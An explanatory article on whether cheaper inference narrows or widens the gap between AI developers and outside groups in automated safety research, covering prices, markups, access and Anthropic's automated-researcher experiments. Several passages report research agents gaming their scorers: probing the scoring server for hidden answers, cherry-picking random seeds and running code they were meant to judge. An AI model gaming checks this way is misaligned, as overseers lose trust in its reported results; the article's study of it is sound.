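# Does cheaper inference narrow or widen the gap between AI developers and outside groups in automated safety research?

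## Who runs the models, who pays for them, and what cheaper means

Automated safety research is AI safety research in which AI agents do part of the work. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, to pursue a task over many steps. In safety research, it may propose an experiment, run it, question another model or analyse the results. Every step requires inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, and inference takes expensive chips. The companies that train the strongest models also control large numbers of chips, so they run their agents at cost. Nearly everyone else buys inference from those companies at prices the companies set. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether cheaper inference narrows or widens the gap between these companies and outside groups.

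Here, a developer is a company that trains frontier models (the most capable of their time) and can run them itself, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. An outside group does safety research without working for a developer. Examples are METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions; the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body; the nonprofits Redwood Research and FAR.AI; and university teams. The 2026 post *Model access for third-parties* lists all of these as "outsiders", along with many grantmakers, forecasters and toolmakers.

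Some groups fall between outsiders and insiders. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models from inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo, under which a team of six works within OpenAI for four months and OpenAI supplies the tools and computing. The team still works for Apollo during those months, but its costs are closer to an insider's.

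Automated safety research currently takes two main forms, one of which is auditing. Suppose a nonprofit suspects that a chatbot which handles refunds will hide its own mistakes. It gives that one-sentence suspicion to an auditor agent, which writes thirty scenarios. In one, the chatbot has refunded the same customer twice, and a manager asks for the day's totals. The agent plays the manager and fakes the replies of the company's ledger, so that the chatbot seems to be working in a real firm. After a dozen exchanges, the agent reads the transcript, marks whether the chatbot admitted the mistake, and changes the scenario to see whether the behaviour persists. By evening the agent has produced a few hundred transcripts, and a human reads the worst. Petri, an open-source tool by Fronsdal and colleagues, works in roughly this way, according to *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on audits of AI agents.

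Other agents look for remedies. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a workspace each, a shared forum and a server that scored their ideas. Their task was to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, and to recover as much as possible of the performance that ideal teaching would have produced. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in seven days. The agents reached 97% after five more days and 800 agent-hours (an agent-hour is one agent working for one hour), at a cost of about $18,000 in tokens and model training, or $22 per agent-hour. In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude work on ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. The agents repeatedly searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it and tested the result, while a separate monitoring agent read each method before it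 ran.

### Tokens, prices and permissions

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model might split "computation" into "com", "put" and "ation" (Bucknall and Trager, 2023, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*). Outside customers pay by the token to use a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send text to the model and get text back. The list price is the published rate per million tokens. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, and the small Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50 for shorter prompts. At these rates, Fable 5.2 costs eighty times as much per token as Haiku 5.5.

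Few careful buyers pay full list price for everything. Anthropic halves the rate for work that can wait in a batch, and charges 2.5% to 10% of the input price, depending on the model, for text it has recently processed and stored. The stored-text discount matters a lot for agents, which reread their whole conversation at every step. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used an agent to check individual tasks in well-known AI benchmarks for faults. Each check cost about $0.60 at list prices, and checking a 500-task benchmark cost $200 to $400. The paper attributes this low cost largely to the discount on stored text.

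Serving cost is what the developer spends on computing to produce the tokens. Markup is price divided by serving cost, so at a markup of 5 the buyer pays five times what the tokens cost to produce. Price lists show only the price, so outsiders have to estimate the serving cost.

A developer's own tokens also have an opportunity cost, because a chip serving a safety researcher cannot serve a customer or train the next model at the same time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company facing this choice, and its reference case assumes that 50% of computing goes to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. Aditya Soni of Reuters reports the nearest thing to a measurement in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research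 went to safety. The share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic called the figures conservative because, when work served safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability.

Rate limits cap a customer's usage regardless of budget. Anthropic's *Rate limits* page lists limits on tokens per minute and caps on monthly spending of $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the customer's tier, with no fixed spending cap for customers who negotiate their own terms. At the nine-agent experiment's cost of $22 per agent-hour, $200,000 a month would pay for about twelve agents running day and night. Soni reports that in August Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its main internal platform. The comparison is rough because the $22 includes some training costs that would not pass through the API, and most of the 30,000 agents were presumably not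 doing safety work.

Permissions differ too. Most publicly available models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and some also have a safety classifier, a separate automated filter that blocks or reroutes certain requests. A helpful-only model is trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse; the post *AI labs can boost external safety research* lists it among the things developers could share with outside researchers. Anyone can download an open-weight model because its developer has published the parameters. As Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* points out, users can run such a model on their own machines, modify it and often operate it for less. But they still need the machines, and running a large model is expensive even when the model itself is free. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* therefore lets outside safety researchers apply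 for free use of a pool of 80 A100 processors.

### Three meanings of "cheaper"

Much of the disagreement about cheaper inference comes from people using the word for different things.

Sometimes cheaper inference means the same model at a lower price. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 at an introductory $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, planned to raise this to $3 and $15 in September 2026, and then cancelled the increase. Anyone who had budgeted for a Sonnet 5 experiment at the higher prices could run it for a third less.

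More often, "cheaper" means the same level of ability at a lower price, usually from a newer model. Claude Opus 4.1 still costs $15 and $75 on Anthropic's list, against $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5. If Opus 5.5 is at least as able as Opus 4.1, the same ability costs at least 73% less. But a buyer who always wants the best model on sale now pays for Fable 5.2, which costs twice as much as Opus 5.5.

A research director ultimately cares about the cost of a finished piece of research. That is the price per token, times the tokens used per attempt, times the attempts needed to get a usable result, plus the cost of human checking. Increases in the other terms can outweigh a fall in the token price. If the price halves but agents use three times as many tokens per project, token spending per project rises 50%. This is quite likely, because using more tokens improves the work. *Autonomous Research Agents*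 (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes experiments in which agents that used more inference for parallel attempts, revision and verification reliably performed better.

The survey also warns that the choice of denominator can reverse a judgment about whether an agent is cheap, as the nine-agent experiment shows. It cost $22 per agent-hour, or $18,000 for a set of methods that worked on a pair of small models. When Anthropic tried the best of those methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with the training systems it uses for its products, the improvement was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no cost for a method that works at that scale. (Anthropic tested only one idea there and regards the failure as a limit of an early trial.) Anthropic's price page puts a one-hour coding session with Opus 5.5 at $0.58, so the cost of an agent-hour can differ by a factor of nearly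 forty, depending on how many tokens the agent uses and what else the bill includes.

Better data on inference costs would help, but researchers seldom publish it. The survey cites Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit of well-known papers that test agents, which found that these papers disclose essentially nothing about inference costs.

### The model as worker and the model as specimen

A safety researcher may use a model to do research or may study the model itself. In the refund example, the auditor agent does the research and the chatbot is the model being studied. Both consume tokens. When a new model matches last year's abilities at a quarter of the price, a group can switch to it for doing research. But a group that wants to know whether last year's model deceives its users still has to test that model, and the cost of running it falls only if its own price does.

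Studying a model can also require other kinds of access. Bucknall and Trager reviewed published papers and interviewed researchers, and sorted what researchers need into five categories: sampling from a model (sending prompts and collecting replies), fine-tuning it with extra training, inspecting its internals, modifying those internals, and having background information such as the training data. They found that sampling alone is enough for many current evaluations, but that interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its output, often has to inspect and modify the internals. Buying more tokens does not provide that access, however low the price.

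People in the field conflate the two uses. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, one commenter distinguishes using AI for "uplift" (how many times faster people work with its help) from studying AI itself, and considers access for the two about equally important. The post's author then notes that METR's "access" to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could be for either use.

Anthropic's experiments show how much outside groups depend on access to the model being studied. In the nine-agent study, copies of a closed model ran experiments on two small open-weight models from the Qwen family. Anthropic has published the code and data, so an outside group with the money could repeat the study today at list prices. In the later work, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours the agents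 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. An outside group can also pay to use Sonnet 5, but Anthropic does not sell access to the Opus 4.8 checkpoint.

### A simple ratio

Simple algebra shows what lower costs can and cannot do when an AI model is used as a worker. The algebraic model below was made for this reference, is deliberately crude, and uses invented figures.

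Suppose an agent-hour costs a developer c, and the developer spends a budget B_L on automated safety research. It gets B_L/c agent-hours. An outside group with budget B_O pays the markup m on every hour and gets B_O/(m·c). Divide the one by the other:

(B_L / c) ÷ (B_O / (m·c)) = m · B_L / B_O

The cost c cancels. A fall in cost that reaches both sides equally leaves the ratio between them where it was.

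Suppose the developer spends $100 million and the outside group $5 million, the markup is 6, and an agent-hour costs the developer $10 at first and $5 later.

| | At $10 an hour | At $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's agent-hours | 10,000,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Outside group's agent-hours | 83,333 | 166,667 |
| Ratio | 120 to 1 | 120 to 1 |
| Difference in hours | 9,916,667 | 19,833,333 |

The budgets differ by a factor of 20, and the markup accounts for the remaining factor of 6. In the last row, the ratio stays the same while the difference in hours doubles, so two people can read the same table and disagree about whether the gap has grown. Which reading is right depends on what the hours are worth, which the ratio doesn't measure.

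### What can move the gap

Cutting the markup is the most direct way to narrow the gap. If it falls from 6 to 2, the ratio in the example drops from 120 to 40. *Model access for third-parties* discusses the case in which developers supply their best internal models with no markup at all, which in the example would leave only the 20 to 1 difference in budgets. Gifts of API credits have the same effect on a small scale. According to *AI labs can boost external safety research*, Anthropic has given some researchers $1,000 or more, and $1,000 buys about 45 agent-hours at $22 each. The effective markup also depends on opportunity cost. If a developer could have sold every token that its safety team uses, the true cost of those tokens to the company is much nearer the list price, so the effective markup is smaller than the accounts suggest.

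Budgets may change when prices do. If the price of agent-hours halves, a developer may decide that they are a better investment and buy three times as many, raising its budget from $100 million to $150 million. If the outside group's grant stays at $5 million, the ratio rises to 180. But if the grant doubles and the developer's budget stays at $100 million, the ratio falls to 60. *Model access for third-parties* optimistically forecasts that outsiders could spend billions of dollars, mostly from philanthropy, during the transition to superintelligent AI. This is one author's view, and it assumes that funders invest well and developers waive the markup.

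The ratio also counts every agent-hour equally, though the developer may have a better model or fewer blocked requests. If one of its hours is worth two of the outsiders', the ratio rises from 120 to 240. Outside groups have to make a similar comparison when choosing a model. If both models use the same number of tokens per hour, a given budget buys twice as many hours of Opus 5.5 as of Fable 5.2, so Opus is the better value only if an hour of Fable is worth less than two of Opus. Usage limits also affect the choice. Falling prices allow more hours under a monthly dollar cap, but they don't raise a cap on tokens per minute.

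The effect of cheaper inference also depends on how research output grows with agent-hours. If a project yields nothing until it has had 100,000 agent-hours, the outside group cannot do it at the old price, which buys only 83,333. At the new price it can buy more than enough. The ratio is still 120 to 1, but the number of organisations able to do the project has gone from one to two, which may be what matters in a field that depends on independent checks.

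Returns can also diminish. If results grow with the square root of hours, a 120-fold advantage in hours gives only an 11-fold advantage in results, both before and after the price cut. Suppose instead that a line of research has a limited number of findings and each further hour turns up fewer new ones. If the share found after h hours is 1 − e^(−h/100,000), the developer finds almost everything at either price, while the outside group finds 57% at the old price and 81% at the new one. In this case, a uniform fall in cost narrows the gap in results even though the ratio of hours stays the same.

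There is a little evidence that adding agents brings diminishing returns. When Anthropic started its nine agents without pointing them in different directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. In the later study, 98% of the methods that agents proposed against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) used a single published technique. A thousand such agents would probably repeat much of one another's work. But even a vague hint about where to begin helped the nine agents a lot, so some of the repetition came from Anthropic's setup, and a developer running agents for millions of hours has a strong reason to learn how to make them explore different ideas.

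## The view that cheaper inference narrows the gap

People who think cheaper inference narrows the gap focus on the smallest budget that can pay for a useful piece of research. They can accept that an equal fall in cost leaves the ratio of agent-hours unchanged. But once an ordinary grant can cover that budget, they argue, it matters less that a developer could do the same research a hundred times over.

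*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports that its human researchers were paid $150 an hour, while the inference to run one research agent cost about $4 an hour. At the human rate, a nonprofit's $500,000 grant would buy about 3,300 hours of work, less than two people do in a year. At $4 an hour, it would buy 125,000 hours, more than sixty people work in a year. Even at the nine-agent experiment's $22 an hour, it would buy about 22,700 hours, or what eleven people work in a year.

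This arithmetic treats an hour of an agent's work as equal to an hour of a person's, but on some tasks the agent does far more in an hour, and on others it produces nothing usable. The view therefore depends on what agents produce per hour, and Anthropic's two experiments are detailed enough to check this.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train and oversee models more capable than they are. Researchers can't test this directly yet, so they have a small, weak model stand in for the human and a larger one for the superhuman system, and measure how much the larger model can learn from the weaker one.

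Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, give the full account of the experiment. In its main task, a model reads two chat replies and has to pick the one that people preferred. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers train the teacher, a model with half a billion parameters called Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, on examples with the correct answers.
2. The teacher labels a second set of examples and gets some of them wrong.
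3. The student, the larger Qwen3-4B-Base, trains on the teacher's labels without seeing the correct ones.
4. The student takes a test on examples that neither model trained on.
5. Another copy of the student trains on the correct answers and takes the same test, which shows how well the student could have done with an ideal teacher.

A student model that simply imitates its teacher will copy the teacher's mistakes. Researchers hope that the larger student already has the relevant ability, and that even faulty labels can bring it out.

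The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ideal score − teacher's score)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher gets 60% of the test right and the ideally trained student gets 80%. A student that gets 65% has recovered 5 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.25. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as the ideally trained student.

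On this measure, the two human researchers scored 0.23 and the agents scored 0.97, or about 65% and 79% on the invented scale above. Some of the agents' methods are easy to follow. One scored 0.75 by training only on the half of the examples where the teacher's labels best matched the larger model's own grouping of the examples.

The comparison with the two researchers somewhat favors the agents, since the researchers only tuned four methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent. It also shows that a lower hourly cost doesn't necessarily make a project cheaper. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at the $150 rate from the later study. The agents cost about $18,000, because each of their hours cost roughly a seventh as much but they used seven times as many. They got a much better result for a similar total, which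 is still good news for a small group, but the group would have needed the $18,000.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. The scoring server held the correct answers, and agents extracted them by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. Some agents trained the same model from many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. On a maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. On a coding task, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge to see whether it worked. Capping submissions stopped the cheating only at a very low limit, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, and ran the main experiment on the chat task because it was harder to cheat on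 than the other two.

The methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, where it doubled the human result. The second best scored 0.75 on maths but made things worse on code. The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 was unsuccessful, gaining only half a point. Anthropic's summary calls the method used in that trial the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, well below the record. The method relied on the larger model having clear preferences between two replies, and on production data those preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's mistakes. The researchers suspect they drew out the preferences poorly, because they tried only the crudest way of asking.

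That failure is a problem for anyone hoping to fix commercial models cheaply, but outside groups can still do this sort of research, and in some respects the experiment suits them very well. Each training run on the small Qwen models took under two hours, and Anthropic published the sandbox (the closed workspace in which the agents run) and the human baselines. A university team can therefore skip months of setup and start from where Anthropic stopped. It might pay more than $18,000, depending on how much of that bill Anthropic calculated at its own cost, but a single grant could still cover it.

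### Ten failures at four dollars an hour

The ten failures in the August study include deception, sycophancy, hallucination and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the fault out of an open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

A run began with four other agents surveying the published research. Each of the five then proposed a method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards. The monitoring agent rejected any method that trained on benchmark data or copied its answers from a stronger model. Each approved method trained the model for about half an hour on one H200, an Nvidia data-centre processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read one another's findings and scores. The run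 ended when the scores stopped rising, or after 48 hours at most.

The scoring resembles PGR. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The overall score was the geometric mean of three to five of these fractions, so a method scored zero if any one benchmark did not improve. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

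On all ten problems, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the gains were partly due to the people who chose the benchmarks.

This study's low costs are its strongest support for the view that cheaper inference narrows the gap. Five agents running for the full 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960 in inference. A run produced roughly 150 scored methods, which need about 75 hours on one processor at half an hour each. Monitoring, scoring and the literature survey add to the cost. Still, trying 150 ways to make a small model more honest now costs about as much as a laptop or two, whereas it would once have taken several researchers months.

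Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 human researchers, each with at least a year in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. If those are clock hours for the whole team of five agents, the inference cost about $130, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

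The paper does not call this a direct comparison, for good reasons. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, which is most of what research involves, while the agents did so throughout. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 noisy measurements, which biases it upwards. Anthropic's summary compares the agents' 85% on deception with 20% for the human researchers, but the 20% is the average of six people's proposals. When Anthropic compared the best method from each group, the agents' method did 20% better.

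Chen and colleagues found that agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from whatever the agents chose as in 30 that started from a human researcher's idea. This less prominent result may matter more to outside groups, because developers employ many of the most experienced safety researchers and small groups struggle to hire them. If agents can find good methods without expert direction, that shortage hurts small groups less. However, agents in both sets first read the same survey of human research, and they worked on failures, such as sycophancy, that people had already identified and learned to measure.

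The August agents cheated less than the April ones, or at least the monitors caught less cheating. A check of all 1,601 methods found cheating in 39, and in two-thirds of those the agent had only rerun the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. The check on general ability was rather loose. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and the test could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A group that wanted to use one of these methods on a model with real users would need to test it much more carefully, which would cost more.

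Anthropic has also released the August software. Outsiders still cannot repeat the repair of the early Opus 4.8 checkpoint, but the obstacle seems to be lack of access rather than cost, since the agents tested only a little over 50 solutions and the winning one needed about 2,400 training examples.

### Problems without a score

Both experiments used problems whose answers a computer can mark. Anthropic says that it deliberately picked one "unusually well-suited to automation" in April, and that most alignment problems are much less neat. This considerably limits the case that cheaper inference narrows the gap. An outside group can buy 125,000 agent-hours, but without a good way to tell which results are right, it would have a very large amount of output to review.

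*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains why agents' research is hard to review. Training pushes agents to produce work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones reviewers miss. These mistakes also differ from human ones, and some arguments may be impossible for any human to judge. Copies of one model are likely to make the same errors because they share their training, so their agreement is weak evidence that a result is correct. The paper concludes that combining such results could lead to far too confident safety assessments. Developers face this problem as much as outside groups do, but they have more staff to check the work.

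*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated research projects at Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit outside the AI developers. Each run generated a couple of hundred pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) written in dense jargon, and researchers who looked through them often came away with the wrong impression of what had happened. The agents sometimes cheated brazenly, and the researchers could not easily predict when. The agents also tended to pursue a higher score while missing the point of the question. Arcadia could evidently afford the runs, and its difficulties came afterwards. The low price of an agent-hour is therefore a poor guide to how many hours people must then spend.

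Experiments may also get longer. The August agents could try 150 ideas because each took half an hour on one processor. Chen and colleagues expect that some of the more serious failures will appear only when a model works on its own for days, and that observing them reliably may take many long runs. They also set twelve agents to work for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters and another twelve on one with 72 billion. At $4 an hour per agent, a week of twelve agents costs about $8,000 in inference, not counting the much larger machines that such models need. Many groups can still afford that, but it is eight times the cost of one of the small runs, and models of 72 billion parameters are far below the frontier.

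So the minimum-cost argument holds only for research with quick experiments and trustworthy scores. Such research is still valuable. If a small group can check for $1,000 whether a published fix for deception works, more people will check, and developers' claims will get more scrutiny than they do now.

### Tooling that outside groups could share

A stronger version of the view is that outsiders could overtake developers in some respects. It appears in the discussion under *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a 2025 post by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. Hobbhahn proposed small organisations, each built around automating one safety idea, and sketched a $2.5 million budget: $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for computing during development, and $400,000 for a final series of runs, each twice as large as the last, to test whether more computing kept improving results. The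 $1.1 million alone would pay for about sixty experiments on the scale of Anthropic's nine-agent study.

One commenter objected that this kind of work needs frontier models and a lot of computing and tooling, so people who want to do it should probably join a developer's safety team. Jacques Thibodeau almost certainly wrote the reply. Its writer mentions working with Ronak Mehta and mentoring an automated interpretability project in a research programme called SPAR, and the funding page of Coordinal Research, a start-up that Thibodeau and Mehta founded, describes Thibodeau the same way.

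Thibodeau argued that outside groups already get frontier models early enough but lack scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory, instructions and somewhere to run experiments. Building it could take more than two years, so he thought they should begin at once and design it to work with each new model. If they pooled their effort, he thought, they could get as much out of the current model as others would get from the next one, or more. Every outside group would then have automated researchers "potentially even better than the lab's", even though the developer had a stronger model. He suggested that support could come from grantmakers, governments and donated computing, and that several million dollars would make a real difference.

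Decent evidence supports the premise that scaffolding matters. Vague hints, such as to try interpretability tools or reweight the data, raised the April agents' final PGR from below 0.7 to 0.97. In August, removing the forum where agents shared findings lowered the sycophancy score from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature survey lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Those last figures come from single runs, and Chen and colleagues call them only suggestive.

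But developers build tooling too. All the evidence in the previous paragraph comes from scaffolding that Anthropic's researchers designed, tested and improved. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) had already presented another Anthropic agent, which finds and repairs safety failures with little human help. Developers can also fit their tools to a new model before anyone outside has used it. Coordinal was an attempt to build what Thibodeau described. In its early days it spent about $100 on each research question, not counting graphics processors. It wound down in 2026, by which time Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, did much of what Coordinal's first tools had done.

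Good scaffolding may also be simpler than Thibodeau supposed. Wen and colleagues report that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps (propose, plan, write code, test, repeat) than when they had no prescribed workflow, though this evidence comes from their development logs, not a controlled test. A developer can copy a short hint or a looser set of instructions in an afternoon, and a more capable model may make some of this scaffolding unnecessary.

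Anthropic gives away much of its tooling, including A3 and the software from both experiments. This supports the modest form of the narrowing view, because a group that starts from a working system needs less money and fewer engineers. It doesn't support the ambitious form, because a group can't overtake a developer by using the tools that the developer has chosen to release.

Thibodeau's stronger argument was that he expected developers to automate their own agendas and be less hands-on with everyone else's, whereas a shared organisation could work directly with many small groups and independent researchers. That leaves room for outside tooling in areas where developers have little interest. One current example is Resolution, a large nonprofit that former members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team are founding with researchers from the nonprofit Timaeus. It is investing heavily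 in automation but aims it at alignment theory, on the grounds that a proof, or even a rough one, can replace hundreds of experiments when deciding which automated work to pursue. If this is right, using theory to choose that work would save Resolution many agent-hours and let it make progress on the same question with a much smaller budget than a developer would need.

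## The view that cheaper inference widens the gap

Some people expect cheaper inference to help a developer with hundreds of thousands of chips more than it helps a small group. They argue that the organization with the most chips and the best model can apply each efficiency improvement sooner and on a larger scale. If a useful safety experiment now costs $1,000, a university can run one, but Anthropic can run a thousand and use the results to plan the next thousand.

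### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the mechanism most carefully, though they apply it to training models, not running them. They start from the fact that any given level of AI performance gets cheaper to reach. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Hardware improved, so a dollar bought more computation, and algorithms improved, so the same result needed less of it. The paper combines the two:

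p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance, p. Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys higher performance, at every level of spending.

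Suppose, with invented numbers, that performance rises by one point whenever either spending or efficiency doubles. A large investor spends $64 million on training, a mid-sized company $8 million and a university team $1 million. A new ability, such as finding security holes in software, appears at 7 points.

| Doublings of efficiency so far | Large investor | Mid-sized company | University team |
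|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 7 | 13 | 10 | 7 |

Everyone eventually gets the ability, but the large investor gets it first. By the time the university team has it, the investor is at 13 points and presumably has other abilities that nobody else can train yet. Pilz and colleagues worry mainly about dangerous abilities, which should usually appear first at the biggest developers for the same reason.

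The lead in the table stays at 6 points, so the two effects alone don't widen the gap. It widens when the paper drops two simplifying assumptions. The first is that everyone's spending stays constant. But the largest developers raised theirs much faster than others did. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million training GPT-4 in 2023. The second is that efficiency gains reach everyone equally. But large developers hire many of the best researchers, keep their algorithms secret and, in some cases, design their own chips, which their staff can probably use earlier and more cheaply than customers can.

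A footnote in the paper adds that if models became good at improving hardware or algorithms, the leading developers could put more and better automated workers on that job and extend their lead. This was speculation in 2023, but much of the argument now depends on it because developers have begun to use their models in this way.

### Does the model apply to running costs?

Pilz and colleagues note that algorithmic efficiency covers both training and running a model, but they analyze only training. The access effect also applies to running costs. If agent-hours get cheaper, more groups can pay for a given piece of research, and the narrowing view is based entirely on this effect.

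The claim that large investors get new abilities first carries over less well. It assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves, an assumption the paper itself relaxes because developers sell access to their models and some publish the parameters. An outside group that rents Claude benefits from Anthropic's training budget. It has to wait out the deployment lag (the time between a developer's first internal use of a model and its release), but once the model is released, both sides work with much the same tool.

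The performance effect changes its form. A fixed inference budget buys more tokens when the price falls, and more tokens don't make the model itself any better. They do allow more attempts, though, and if a program can check the answers, many attempts can achieve what a few cannot. Suppose that an outside group can afford 10 attempts at a problem and a developer can afford 1,200, which is the 120 to 1 ratio from the earlier example. Then the price falls by 90% and both can afford ten times as many. On an easier problem, each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of success, and on a harder one, 1 in 10,000. If the attempts are independent, these are the chances that at least one succeeds:

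| | Outside group | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problem, old price | 10% | almost 100% |
| Easier problem, new price | 63% | almost 100% |
| Harder problem, old price | 0.1% | 11% |
| Harder problem, new price | 1% | 70% |

Cheaper inference narrows the gap on the easier problem, because the developer was already certain to solve it. On the harder problem, the gap grows from 11 percentage points to 69. So the same price cut can narrow or widen the gap, depending on how hard the remaining problems are. If the most important safety problems are also the hardest, as seems likely, this favours the widening view. But the example depends on a reliable way to tell which of 12,000 attempts succeeded. Without one, the developer's extra attempts are much less useful.

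Efficiency gains also reach the two sides at different times. When a developer halves the cost of serving a model, its own agents become cheaper immediately, but customers benefit only when it lowers its price. In the earlier example, an agent-hour cost the developer $10 and the outside group $60. If the cost falls to $5 and the price stays at $60, the markup rises from 6 to 12 and the ratio of agent-hours from 120 to 240. Competition limits how long this can last. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks that fierce competition from open-source models tends to hold prices below what AI is worth to its buyers.

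### Thirty thousand agents

Until recently, outsiders knew little about how heavily developers used their own models. In September 2026, Anthropic published some figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and said it would expect them to change if developers agreed to slow down together. The post reports about 30,000 agents running at once in August, counting only those on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

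Anthropic also estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using a scale by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic made these ratings itself from Slack messages and other internal records, so they may be generous, but such a large increase in six months is hard to explain by generous ratings alone.

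In Anthropic's August study of alignment failures, inference for one agent cost about $4 an hour. At that rate, an outside group would pay $120,000 an hour to run a fleet of 30,000 agents, or about $1.05 billion to run it day and night for a year. A $500,000 grant would cover a little over four hours.

The estimate is rough because the $4 comes from a different system, and the agents on the internal platform may use other models and far more or fewer tokens. The annual bill would be about $5.8 billion at $22 an hour, the rate in the nine-agent experiment, and about $150 million at $0.58 an hour, the rate Anthropic's price page gives for coding with Opus 5.5.

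Anthropic has also not said how much of the time a "running" agent is working. An agent that is waiting for an experiment to finish uses hardly any tokens. Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If 30,000 agents ran throughout the month, that is about 45 decisions per agent-hour, or one every 80 seconds. Agents often act faster than that, so probably either many were waiting or each decision involved a lot of reading and thinking. Most of the work was building products and better models, not making models safe.

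A developer can easily afford this. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its cash on hand at $131 billion. Even at the $4 rate, the fleet would cost about 1.6% of revenue, and Anthropic's real cost is presumably lower because it doesn't pay its own markup.

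### Demand that grows as prices fall

When something gets cheaper, people buy more of it, sometimes so much more that they spend more in total. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is 1, halving the price doubles the amount people buy, and their spending doesn't change. If it is higher than 1, their spending rises as the price falls.

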